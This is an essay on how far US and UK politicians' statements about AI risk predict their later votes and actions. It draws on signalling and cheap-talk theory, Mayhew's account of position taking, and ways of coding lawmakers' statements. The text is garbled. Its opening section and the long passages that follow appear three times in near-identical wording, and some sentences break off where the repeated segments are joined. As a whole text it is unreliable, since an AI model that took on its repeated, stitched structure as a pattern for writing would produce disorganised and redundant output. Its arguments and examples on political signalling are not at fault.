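# How far politicians' public statements about AI risk predict what they later do

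## What makes a political statement informative

Politicians in the United States and the United Kingdom now often speak about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), including lost jobs, criminal misuse and, in some speeches, human extinction. Voters, campaign groups and AI companies listen for signs of what the speaker will later vote for, sign or block. Two academic fields were studying how reliable such signs are long before AI became a political subject. Economists have asked when people can learn from someone's words or actions what that person knows and may have reason to misreport. Political scientists have asked why legislators take the public positions they do.

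Suppose a US senator says on television that AI could destroy humanity. Some senators who say this would vote against their party's leaders if necessary, and lose donors, to regulate the technology. Others would not make those sacrifices, even if they believe what they said. If 30 of the 100 senators are willing to make them and all 100 make the statement, hearing it leaves the probability that the speaker is one of the 30 at 30%. If only those 30 make it, a listener can be certain that the speaker is one of them. Most real cases presumably fall somewhere between, depending on which senators find the statement worth making.

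A signal is anything a speaker says or does from which others infer intentions they cannot see. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning. A costly signal is a statement or act that a speaker without the intention it implies would lose too much by making or going back on. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, applies much the same idea to AI policy, where the sender of a costly signal suffers political, reputational or financial harm for backing down.

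### Signals with a price

The standard account of why a signal's cost matters comes from the labour market. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) considers an employer who cannot see how able applicants are before hiring them. Group I applicants are worth 1 to the employer and Group II applicants are worth 2. Anyone can buy any amount of education, which has no effect on productivity in the model. An amount y costs y for a Group I applicant but only y/2 for a Group II applicant. Spence counts psychic costs and time as well as money, so one can think of the abler group as finding the same course half as painful.

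Now suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education belongs to Group II and anyone with less belongs to Group I, and pays wages of 2 and 1 accordingly. A Group I applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he gets without studying. A Group II applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than 1. So Group II studies and Group I does not, which confirms the employer's belief and gives him no reason to revise it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the types send different signals, so anyone who sees the signal knows the type. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works. A threshold of 0.8 fails because a Group I applicant who studies would end up with 1.2, so everybody would enrol and the employer would discover that he is overpaying.

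In a pooling equilibrium, both types send the same signal. Suppose the two groups in Spence's model are equal in size, so that an applicant picked at random is worth 1.5 to an employer. The employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. After the cost of studying, Group I nets 1.1 and Group II nets 1.3. Both do better than the 1 they would get without studying, so everyone studies and education doesn't help the employer tell the groups apart. Spence concluded that a job market can sustain entry requirements that serve no function. Concern about AI could play the same role in campaigns, with every candidate expressing it because its absence would look odd.

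In the same model, the signal can disappear even though the applicants and the cost of education stay the same. If the threshold is still 1.5 and the wage for educated applicants is still 2, but the employer assumes that people without education are an ordinary mixture of both groups, worth 1.5 on average, Group II nets 1.25 with education and 1.5 without it. Its members stop studying because the employer no longer treats a lack of education as evidence of low productivity. Similarly, a senator who would accept political losses to regulate AI has little reason to prove it while the people whose opinions matter to her already give her the benefit of the doubt. Her silence is then weak evidence that she would not act.

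An act separates the two types only if it costs the wrong type more. Had education cost both groups the same, employers could not have used it to tell them apart, however high the cost. An hour-long speech on the Senate floor takes an hour from either of our senators. But if both publicly promise to vote for a particular bill, only the senator who plans to break the promise expects to face consequences for breaking it. Spence also requires that signals exist in the right cost range, a condition that seems to me easy to overlook in politics.

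## What makes a political statement informative

Politicians in the United States and the United Kingdom now speak often about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), such as lost jobs, criminal misuse and, in some speeches, human extinction. Voters, campaign groups and AI companies listen for signs of what the speaker will later vote for, sign or block. Economists and political scientists were studying how much such statements reveal long before AI became a political subject. Economists have asked when one person can learn from another's words or actions something that the other knows and may have reason to misreport, and political scientists have asked why legislators take particular public positions.

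Suppose a US senator says on television that AI could destroy humanity. Suppose also that 30 of the 100 senators would vote against their party's leaders and lose donors, if necessary, to regulate AI, while the other 70 would do neither, even if they believe the statement. If all 100 senators make the statement, hearing it doesn't help a listener tell whether the speaker is one of the 30, and the chance remains 30%. If only those 30 make it, the listener can be sure. Most real cases presumably lie somewhere in between, depending on which senators find the statement worth making.

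A signal is anything a speaker says or does from which others infer intentions they cannot see. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning. A costly signal is a statement or act that a speaker without the intention it implies would lose too much by making or going back on. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, applies much the same idea to AI policy, describing costly signals as those whose senders suffer political, reputational or financial damage if they back down.

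### Signals with a price

The standard account of why a signal's cost matters comes from the labour market. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot see how able applicants are before hiring them. Group I applicants are worth 1 to the employer and Group II applicants are worth 2. Anyone can buy any amount of education, which in the model has no effect on productivity. An amount y costs y for a member of Group I but only y/2 for a member of Group II. These costs include time and psychological strain as well as money, so the abler group can be thought of as finding the same course half as hard.

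Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education belongs to Group II and anyone with less belongs to Group I, and pays them wages of 2 and 1 respectively. A Group I applicant who studies nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he gets without studying. A Group II applicant who studies nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than 1. So only Group II studies, which confirms the employer's belief and gives him no reason to revise it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types send different signals and anyone who sees the signal can tell the type. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works. A threshold of 0.8 fails because a Group I applicant who studies would net 1.2, so everyone would study and the employer would find that he was overpaying.

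In a pooling equilibrium, both types send the same signal. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, so an average applicant is worth 1.5 to the employer, who pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. After the cost of studying, Group I nets 1.1 and Group II nets 1.3. Both amounts are more than 1, so everyone gets the certificate and the employer can't use it to tell the groups apart. Spence concluded that a job market can sustain entry requirements that serve no function. Expressions of concern about AI could come to play the same role in campaigns, with every candidate making them because their absence would look odd.

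In the same model, the signal can disappear without any change in the groups or the cost of education, if the employer stops treating a lack of education as evidence of low productivity. Suppose the threshold is still 1.5 and the wage for educated applicants is still 2, but the employer now assumes that people without education are an ordinary mixture of both groups, worth 1.5 on average. Members of Group II would net 1.25 by studying and 1.5 by not studying, so they stop. By the same logic, a senator who would accept political losses to regulate AI has little reason to prove it while the people she cares about already give her the benefit of the doubt. Her silence is then weak evidence that she would not act.

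In Spence's model, education can distinguish the abler group from the less able only if it costs the less able more. Likewise, a political statement is informative only if making it is more burdensome for a politician who won't follow through. An hour-long speech on the Senate floor takes an hour whether or not the senator intends to act on it. A public promise to vote for a particular bill is more informative, because only a senator who plans to break it expects to face consequences for breaking it. Spence adds that signals of a suitable size must be available. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish the groups and three would cost the abler group too much. A legislator whose only options are a press release and an open break with her party may face the same problem.

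Many signals only partly separate one type of person from another. *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes on international crises, models a state that can escalate a dispute in the hope that its opponent gives way. Winning is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. Escalation lowers a tough state's payoff by 5. If it lowers a weak state's payoff by 11, even a successful bluff loses 1, so weak states never escalate and the opponent can infer that any state that does is tough. If it lowers a weak state's payoff by only 7, a successful bluff gains 3, and some weak states will bluff. In that case, if the opponent initially thinks the state is equally likely to be tough or weak, Slantchev's formula implies that weak states escalate a quarter of the time and tough states always do. An opponent who sees escalation should then become 80 percent confident that the state is tough,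 because tough states are four times as likely to escalate as weak ones (a likelihood ratio of 4). A signal may be uninformative when the sender already has a good reputation. If the opponent starts out more than 80 percent sure that the state is tough, there is an equilibrium in which every state escalates and she learns nothing from it.

Spence's job market differs from a legislature in two ways, one that makes political statements more informative and one that makes them less so. First, his applicants rarely look for work and have no reputation to protect, and Spence says that signalling costs take the place of the reputation that more prominent people acquire. A senator speaks in public every week for years, so even a statement that carries no obvious penalty can hurt her later if she drops it. Second, Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each worker is and corrects his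 beliefs, but a voter may never learn what a senator would have done, because the relevant bill never reached the floor.

Spence also distinguished signals, which a person can alter, from indices, which a person cannot. Age and past record are indices. So are a senator's earlier votes, and her party is nearly one. An observer could predict a good deal about her from these alone, so her statements about AI are informative only to the extent that they improve that prediction.

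### Talk without a price

Even when a statement has no direct consequences for the speaker, it can be informative if the speaker and listener want partly the same thing. Two people with identical interests can tell each other the truth and be believed, while two poker players with money on the table learn nothing from each other's assurances. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases in between, where the speaker knows a fact and would like the listener to act somewhat differently from what the fact warrants. They proved that in equilibrium the speaker divides the range of possible facts into blocks and reports, in effect, only which block the truth is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

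*Lecture 4*, from an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024), contains a numerical example that translates easily into politics. Suppose each senator privately knows how far she would go to regulate AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely. A campaign group wants to give her an amount of help that matches her position, but she wants 0.1 more than that. Senators would not keep reporting their exact positions, because if the group believed them, a senator at 0.5 would claim 0.6, and the group would soon stop believing their reports.

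An arrangement with two vague messages can last. Senators below 0.3 say that AI is not a priority for them, and the group, knowing only that they are between 0 and 0.3, gives 0.15. Senators above 0.3 say that AI could destroy humanity, and the group gives 0.65. The senator at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so she has no preference between the messages. Everyone below her prefers the first message and everyone above her prefers the second, so no senator gains by switching. If the senators want only 0.05 more than their due, three messages can last, with cutoffs at about 0.13 and 0.47. If they want at least 0.25 more, no message is informative and the group should ignore what they say on the subject.

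The strongest statements cover the widest range of positions. In the example, that range runs from 0.3 to 1, so a senator with mild sympathies and one who would give up her seat would both use the sentence about destroying humanity. Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the size of the exaggeration. An admission of indifference is therefore comparatively precise. Wolitzky reports later work built on the same intuition, that a speaker known to exaggerate upwards should be believable when she admits to the lowest position. A campaigner who hears "I have not thought much about AI" can probably take it at face value.

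None of this guarantees that political statements are informative. Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which speakers say whatever they like, listeners ignore them, and neither side gains by changing. Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions, that both sides do better on average in the equilibrium with the most detailed communication, and Wolitzky notes that they argued informally for expecting that one. But their argument is about what sensible people would settle on, so finding out whether politicians and their audiences have settled on it for AI requires checking what politicians went on to do.

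A harder case is a senator who wants the group's support whatever her real views are. If she says only how much AI matters to her, she will always claim the maximum, so the claim is uninformative. Comparisons can still help. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two goods, who cares only about making a sale, tells the buyer which is better. The buyer has no reason to doubt it, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. By analogy, a senator who says she would put AI ahead of a cause dear to another group of supporters reveals more than one who says AI matters enormously. Wolitzky doubts how robust the result is, though. A seller with a slight private reason to prefer selling one of the goods may recommend it even if the other is better, and politicians usually have such reasons.

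The theory has mostly dealt with speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it, and speakers who can lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models the case in between, where a speaker can lie but has some disincentive to do so.

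## What makes a political statement informative

Politicians in the United States and the United Kingdom now often speak about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), including job losses, criminal misuse and, in some speeches, human extinction. Voters, campaign groups and AI companies look to these statements for signs of how the speaker will later vote and which bills they will sign or block. Economists and political scientists were studying how informative such statements are long before AI became a political subject. Economists have asked when people can learn what someone else knows from that person's words or actions, given that the person may have reason to misreport it. Political scientists have asked why legislators take particular public positions.

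A political statement is informative to the extent that politicians who will act on it are more likely to make it than those who won't. Suppose 30 of the 100 US senators would vote against their party's leaders if necessary, and accept losing donors, to regulate AI. The other 70 would do neither, although they may sincerely believe AI is dangerous. If all 100 say on television that AI could destroy humanity, a listener who hears one of them say it learns nothing about which group that senator is in, and the chance that the senator is one of the 30 is still 30%. If only those 30 say it, the listener knows the senator is one of them. Most real cases presumably lie somewhere between, depending on which senators find the statement worth making.

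A signal is anything a speaker says or does from which others infer intentions they cannot see. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning. A costly signal is a statement or act that a speaker without the implied intention would lose too much by making or going back on. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, applies much the same idea to AI policy, describing costly signals as those whose sender would lose political standing, reputation or money by backing down.

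### Signals with a price

The standard account of why the cost of a signal matters is a model of the labour market in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how able applicants are before hiring them. A Group I applicant is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II applicant is worth 2. Applicants can get any amount of education, which does not affect their productivity in the model. An amount y costs a Group I applicant y but a Group II applicant only y/2. These costs include time and psychic strain as well as money, so one can think of the abler group as finding the same course half as hard.

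Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education belongs to Group II and anyone with less belongs to Group I, and pays them 2 and 1 respectively. A Group I applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he gets without studying. A Group II applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than 1. So only Group II studies, which confirms the employer's belief and gives him no reason to revise it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which the types send different signals and anyone who sees the signal knows the type. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works. A threshold of 0.8 fails because a Group I applicant who studies would end up with 1.2, so everyone studies and the employer discovers that he is overpaying.

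In a pooling equilibrium, both types send the same signal. If the two groups are equal in size, a random applicant is worth 1.5 on average, so the employer could pay 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Group I then nets 1.1 by studying and Group II nets 1.3. Both amounts are more than 1, so everyone gets the education, and it carries no information about which group an applicant belongs to. Spence concluded that a job market can sustain entry requirements that serve no function. Expressions of concern about AI could come to play the same role in campaigns, with every candidate making them because silence would look odd.

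In the same model, the signal can disappear when only the employer's beliefs change. Suppose the threshold stays at 1.5 and the wage for educated applicants at 2, but the employer now assumes that people without education are an ordinary mixture of both groups, worth 1.5 on average. Group II would net 1.25 by studying and 1.5 by not studying, so it stops. Similarly, a senator who would make sacrifices to regulate AI has little reason to prove it while the people she cares about already give her the benefit of the doubt. Her silence is then weak evidence that she would not act.

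A political act is informative only if it is harder on a politician who doesn't mean it than on one who does. In Spence's model, education could not distinguish the two groups if it cost them both the same, however high the cost. Likewise, an hour-long speech on the Senate floor takes an hour whether or not the senator is sincere. A public promise to vote for a particular bill is more informative because only a senator who plans to break it expects to face the consequences of doing so. Spence adds that signals must be available at suitable levels. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish the groups and three would not be worthwhile for the abler group. A legislator whose only options are a press release and an open break with her party may face the same problem.

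Many signals only partly separate one type of person from another. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on international crises, Slantchev (2014) analyzes a state that can escalate a dispute in the hope that its opponent gives way. Winning is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. Escalation lowers a tough state's payoff by 5. If it lowers a weak state's payoff by 11, even a successful bluff loses 1, so weak states never escalate and the opponent can trust the signal. If it lowers a weak state's payoff by 7, a successful bluff gains 3, and some weak states will bluff. In that case, if the opponent initially thinks the state is equally likely to be tough or weak, Slantchev's formula implies that tough states always escalate and weak states do so a quarter of the time. Seeing escalation should then raise her confidence that the state is tough from 50 to 80 percent. Tough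 states are four times as likely to escalate as weak ones, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 4. But if the state's reputation makes her more than 80 percent sure from the start that it is tough, there is an equilibrium in which both types always escalate and she learns nothing.

Politics differs from Spence's job market in two ways, one that can make statements more informative and one that can make them less so. Spence's applicants look for work rarely and have no reputation to protect, and he remarks that signalling costs take the place of the reputation that more prominent people acquire. A senator speaks in public every week for years, so dropping a position can hurt her later even if taking it carried no visible penalty. But the employer in the model eventually finds out how productive each worker is and corrects his beliefs, while a voter may never find out what a senator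 would have done on a bill that never reached the floor.

Spence also distinguished signals, which a person can alter, from indices, which a person cannot. Age and past record are indices, so a senator's earlier votes are too, and her party very nearly is. An observer could predict a good deal about her from these alone, so her statements about AI are informative only to the extent that they improve on that prediction.

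### Talk without a price

A statement can be informative even when lying carries no penalty, provided the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. Two people with identical interests can tell each other the truth and be believed, while two poker players playing for money learn nothing from each other's assurances. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between, where the speaker knows a fact, the listener must act on it, and the speaker wants a somewhat different action from the one the fact warrants. It proves that in equilibrium the speaker divides the range of possible facts into blocks and reports, in effect, only which block the truth is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

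*Lecture 4* from an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a numerical version that is easy to apply to politics. Suppose each senator privately knows how far she would go to regulate AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely. A campaign group wants to give her an amount of help that matches her position, but she wants 0.1 more than that. Senators would not keep reporting their positions exactly, because if the group believed them, a senator at 0.5 would claim 0.6, and the group would soon stop believing the reports.

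Two vague messages can still be informative when each senator wants 0.1 more than her due. Senators below 0.3 say that AI is not a priority for them, and the group, knowing only that they are between 0 and 0.3, gives 0.15. Senators above 0.3 say that AI could destroy humanity, and the group gives 0.65. The senator at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so she does not care which message she sends. Everyone below her prefers the milder message and everyone above her the stronger one, so no senator gains by switching. If the senators want only 0.05 more than their due, there can be three informative messages, with breaks at about 0.13 and 0.47. If they want at least 0.25 more, no message is informative and the group should ignore what they say on the subject.

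The strongest language covers the widest stretch of the scale. In the example it covers 0.3 to 1, so a senator with mild sympathies and one who would give up her seat both use the sentence about destroying humanity. Each block is wider than the one below it by four times the size of the exaggeration. An admission of indifference is comparatively precise. Wolitzky describes later work based on a related intuition, that a speaker known to exaggerate upwards should be believable when she admits to the lowest position. A campaigner who hears "I have not thought much about AI" can probably believe it.

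None of this guarantees that political statements are informative. Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling equilibrium", in which speakers say whatever they like, listeners ignore them, and neither side gains by changing. Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions, that both sides do better on average in the equilibrium where statements convey the most detail, and they argued informally for expecting that one. Their argument is about what sensible people would settle on, so whether politicians and their audiences have settled on it for AI has to be checked against what the politicians later did.

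A harder case is a senator who wants the group's support whatever her real views are. If she only has to say how much she cares about AI, she will always claim to care as much as possible, so her claim is uninformative. A comparison can still be informative. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two goods, who cares only about making a sale, tells the buyer which is better. The seller has no reason to lie about this, and the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By analogy, a senator who says she would put AI ahead of a cause her other supporters care deeply about reveals more about her priorities than one who says AI matters enormously. The result may be fragile, though, because a seller with even a slight private reason to push one good may recommend it whether or not it is better, and politicians usually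 have private reasons.

Theorists have mostly studied speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it, and speakers who can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models the case in between, where a speaker can lie but faces a penalty for it. Most public statements by politicians probably fit this case. A reporter can quickly check "I voted for the bill" but can never check "I lie awake over this", yet an opponent can replay either statement in an advertisement.

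### Rewards for the position itself

The campaign group in the example cares what the senator will do, but many of a politician's listeners do not care or cannot find out. Mayhew's *Congress* (1974), a book on how the wish for re-election shapes what members do, sorts their electoral activities into three types. Advertising spreads the member's name in a favourable light with little mention of issues. Credit claiming is trying to persuade people that the member personally made the government do something they wanted. Position taking, in which the member is "a speaker rather than a doer", is publicly stating a judgement on anything that interests political actors.

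Members of Congress can credibly claim credit for a dam or a post office, but this works badly on large issues. A voter who hears one of 535 members claim to have curbed inflation has every reason to doubt it and no easy way to check. Members therefore take positions on large issues instead. AI regulation looks like one of these issues, because a senator can plausibly tell voters that she wants AI to be safe but not that she made it safe.

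Mayhew's examples show how much politicians' words can differ from the results they achieve. One House member who had sponsored an act found that his constituents did not care about his role, so he told them only that he supported it. Edward Roybal, a California congressman during the Vietnam War, could give a patriotic speech to veterans and an anti-war speech to young Chicanos on the same day, and saw no inconsistency. Senator James Vardaman of Mississippi campaigned for years on repealing the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote because of race. The political scientist V. O. Key thought the proposal was an ideal campaign issue because it was hopeless.

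Cosponsoring a bill in Congress, which means formally adding one's name to it, can be just as easy. In early 1973, 76 senators backed a measure to withhold trade concessions from the Soviet Union until it let Jews emigrate without heavy exit fees. One northern senator explained that signing offended nobody, but not signing might offend some Jewish voters at home. A signature given for that reason is much like Spence's worthless certificate, because it reveals little about what the senator will do later.

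Still, positions constrain politicians to some degree. Mayhew thought most members of Congress usually did best to cling to the positions they had already taken, which is a reason to expect even opportunistic statements to last for some time. Members cannot avoid taking sides on a roll-call vote, where the clerk records each legislator's choice by name, though they can vote one way on sending a bill back to committee and the other way on passing it. Mayhew cites an estimate by Robert Erikson that an unusually liberal House Republican won at least 6 percent more of the two-party vote than an extreme conservative would have won in the same district.

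He admitted that it was hard to measure how much positions in general move voters, and much of his evidence consists of interviews, profiles and stories about particular elections. He shows more convincingly that members believe positions matter. That belief is what matters when reading a senator's remarks about AI, because it is enough to produce them.

Under his definition, a vote is itself a way of taking a position, and according to *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, most empirical studies of position taking have looked at roll-call votes. So we cannot assume that every vote is an action we can test the senator's words against, since a vote for a popular bill that everyone expects to fail may be just another statement.

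### Sincerity, action and policy

People who discuss a politician's warning about AI tend to confuse whether she is sincere, whether she will act, and whether policy will change. A politician who doesn't mean her warning may still act on it, and policy may change even if she does nothing.

A senator who sincerely fears AI may still do nothing about it, because she thinks regulation would hand the lead to a rival country or because she cares more about keeping her seat. Opportunists, meanwhile, sometimes do a great deal. Mayhew describes Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, who responded to a surprisingly narrow win in 1962 by seeking a reputation in consumer affairs. According to an account Mayhew quotes, Magnuson emerged as a national legislative leader on the subject, with an energetic staff behind him. Anyone who had predicted in 1963 that he would do little because his motive was electoral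 would have been wrong, even if they had judged the motive correctly.

Something similar happened with the first federal minimum wage bill, which was stuck in the House Rules Committee in 1937. After two candidates who had campaigned for it won Senate primaries in Florida and Alabama, members rushed to sign the petition to bring it to the floor, and it later passed. It seems more likely that they were responding to the primaries than that so many of them had changed their beliefs that week.

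The fate of a bill is poor evidence about any one of its supporters, because it depends on everyone else as well. A senator can keep her word and still see the bill fail, or do nothing and see it become law. In the models above, what matters to the listener is the senator's willingness to act, which the listener can't observe directly. Her sincerity is often a good clue to that willingness, but outsiders can rarely check it.

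### The instruments

Some of the ways politicians act on AI reveal more about an individual politician than others. A cosponsor puts her name on a bill but is not bound to vote for it, and most bills never come to a vote. A roll-call vote records how each member voted, although party leaders largely decide what members vote on. A close equivalent in the House of Commons is the division, in which members vote by walking through one of two lobbies.

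The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a vote, if no senator objects. When a bill passes this way, an observer learns almost nothing about the 99 senators who kept quiet, some of whom may not have read it. An objection is more informative because it stops the bill and is tied to a named senator, though senators sometimes object on a colleague's behalf. A president or governor can veto a bill, refusing to let it become law. The legislature can override the veto, in Congress with two thirds of each chamber, but the decision to veto belongs to one person, who cannot blame a lack of votes.

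The content of a bill matters as much as the procedure. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. Under floor preemption, it overrides only weaker state laws, and states may pass stricter ones. Without that limit, a federal AI law can leave less regulation in place than the states already had, and a senator who has called for "national rules on AI" could in good faith have meant either kind of law. Bills also differ in what they cover. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power used to train them. A senator who says that AI could destroy humanity is talking about frontier AI, and her vote to ban faked intimate images concerns a different danger.

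## Recording what a politician said about AI risk

Comparing a senator's words with her later votes requires a record of the words that a second person can check. The record should include the exact sentence, its source and date, which danger she meant, how specific a commitment she made, who was listening, and whether she raised the subject or answered a question. Coders should ideally make this record before looking up any votes, because a coder who already knows how a senator voted may interpret her words to match the vote.

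### Five things to note

Politicians who say they worry about AI often worry about very different things. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published on the website of Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, describes a House subcommittee roundtable held on 16 April 2026. James Walkinshaw feared that federal employees were feeding sensitive government data to chatbots. William Timmons asked about fake pornography, John McGuire worried that military AI might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers kill, and Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy use. Eli Crane asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Recording all five only as "concerned about AI" would not help predict their votes on any particular bill.

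Most of what politicians say about AI's dangers fits into five groups: human extinction, misuse by criminals or hostile states, lost jobs, harm to children, and losing to China. The remarks about government data, military refusals and energy fit none of these, so a coder also needs an "other" category. Which group a politician talks about depends partly on party. Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, reported on 28 congressional hearings from 2023 in *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023). It found that Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour.

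Fear of losing to China is the easiest worry to misclassify. A senator who calls AI the gravest threat of the century may mean that China could build it first, and may therefore vote against anything that slows American companies down. The same fear can lead to the opposite vote. At the April roundtable, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, warned that the country risked losing its edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns. So the coder should record the worry separately from whether the speaker wants more restriction, wants less, or has not said.

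How specific a statement is determines whether anyone can check it later. The least specific statements name a danger without asking for anything, as when Representative Ted Lieu acknowledged that AI could "destroy the world, literally" (Roe 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI*). Calls for action that don't say which action are more specific, and statements that name a policy the speaker supports or rejects are more specific still. The most specific statements name a bill, or an act that the speaker can perform. For example, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) *Learning Policy Processes from Social Media* (Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues 2026) applies a coarser division, between problems and solutions, to 1.68 million posts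 by US senators, and tests whether machine-learning models can reproduce experts' classifications.

The Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) scored candidates only on how specifically their websites addressed AI. In late August 2024 the group's staff read the websites of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates, of senators in battleground states and of Senate candidates for open seats. They gave a green light for at least one specific AI proposal, yellow for mentioning AI without one, and red for not mentioning it. Because the group took no view on the merits, a candidate could earn green by proposing to regulate AI companies or to leave them alone.

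Audience matters because a politician can say different things to different people, as Edward Roybal did in his two Vietnam speeches in one day. The channel is a usable proxy for the audience, since a newsletter goes mostly to constituents and a post on X can reach reporters and activists anywhere. The dataset behind *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) covers members' tweets, Facebook posts and email newsletters from 2009 to 2022, so a researcher could use it to check whether a member sounds the same in all three. The intended audience won't always be clear, though. In *Rhetoric and Representation*, Foley (2024) points out that elected officials are good at addressing several audiences at once, and that a floor speech may be meant for voters or colleagues and have little to do with the bill under debate.

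A politician who raises AI unprompted has chosen to draw public attention to it, while an answer shows only what she says when someone else brings it up. On 3 November 2026 Senator Ed Markey replied to an X user who had suggested televised trials of technology executives, writing that opponents would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes the post and describes a tracker of lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies. Such promises are fairly easy to check, because a committee either issues a subpoena or doesn't. A prompted answer can also commit the politician to nothing. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, declined as late as October to rule out a special House committee on AI. A coder should not record that as support for one.

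The date of a statement shows whether it came before the vote and helps readers interpret it, because the subject of debate changes over time. According to Chamber of Progress, lawmakers began 2023 talking about a new federal agency for AI and ended it discussing specific harms, sector by sector. A remark about "regulating AI" from that January may therefore refer to a different policy than one from that December.

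### Two statements from the same week

In mid-September 2026, after several grim warnings from AI industry leaders, the House leaders of both parties spoke about AI risk. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes them one after the other.

| | Hakeem Jeffries, Democratic minority leader | Mike Johnson, Republican Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Words | AI "requires decisive congressional action immediately" | "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" |
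| Danger meant | Harm to Americans' health, safety and well-being, cause not named | Losing to China |
| Direction | More restriction ("slowing things down") | Against one restriction |
| Specificity | Calls for action, content left open | Names a policy he rejects |
| Audience | General public, through the press | General public, through the press |
| Volunteered or prompted | Unknown | Unknown |
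| Date | 14 September 2026 | 15 September 2026 |
| What would break it | Nothing definite | Backing a moratorium on AI development |

Jeffries could later support compulsory audits of AI companies, a bill on chatbots and children, or a new committee, and claim each time that this was the action he had meant. "Immediately" is also hard to check, because most members were leaving Washington that week until after the November election, and a minority leader doesn't decide what the House votes on. His remark is still more useful than Lieu's because it shows a direction.

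Johnson's remark is testable, but the coder has to settle the edge cases in advance. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored an AI Data Center Moratorium Act, and a pause on building data centres is arguably different from a pause on developing AI. If Johnson backed a data centre pause, his critics and his staff would disagree about whether he had broken his word. It is much easier to decide how to code that case before anyone knows whether he will back one.

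In the same remarks, Johnson said that "AI is serious" and that it should be done safely, which is compatible with any vote he might cast. So it makes more sense to code each sentence than to give each politician a single label, which for Johnson would average a platitude with a commitment. His commitment to oppose a moratorium is testable, but it adds little information, because most observers would have expected a Republican Speaker in 2026 to oppose one anyway.

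### Two attempts to code all of Congress

Roe's survey of every member's position on AI appeared in January 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. It cost a few hundred dollars. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried that AI threatened humanity's existence, and how far competition with China drove their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant that competition with China was one motive among others, and 100 meant that it was the only motive.

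Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roe concluded that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously and listed 21 names, from Sanders to Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The accompanying notes describe seven of the 21 as mainly or only concerned with winning a race, usually against China, and warn against treating the whole list as likely supporters of safety rules. Scoring each danger separately helps show this difference. The instructions for the existential risk score told GPT-4o to look for fear of a risk to humanity and "not just the US", so a member could score high on AGI and low on extinction.

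Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, used a simpler scheme for an article published in June 2026. Mathur collected public statements and AI bills from as many members as possible and sorted the members into "critical", "positive" or "mixed". Sponsoring a bill for stronger safeguards, or making a sceptical remark, would probably put a member in "critical". Senator Ron Wyden's warning that without new rules the executive branch could trample on privacy was one such remark. Arguing for deregulation to speed AI up would probably put a member in "positive", as with Senator Mike Lee's article calling for easier permits for AI infrastructure. Mathur found enough material to place 256 members and called the method "inherently subjective". (The party totals in the article, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.)

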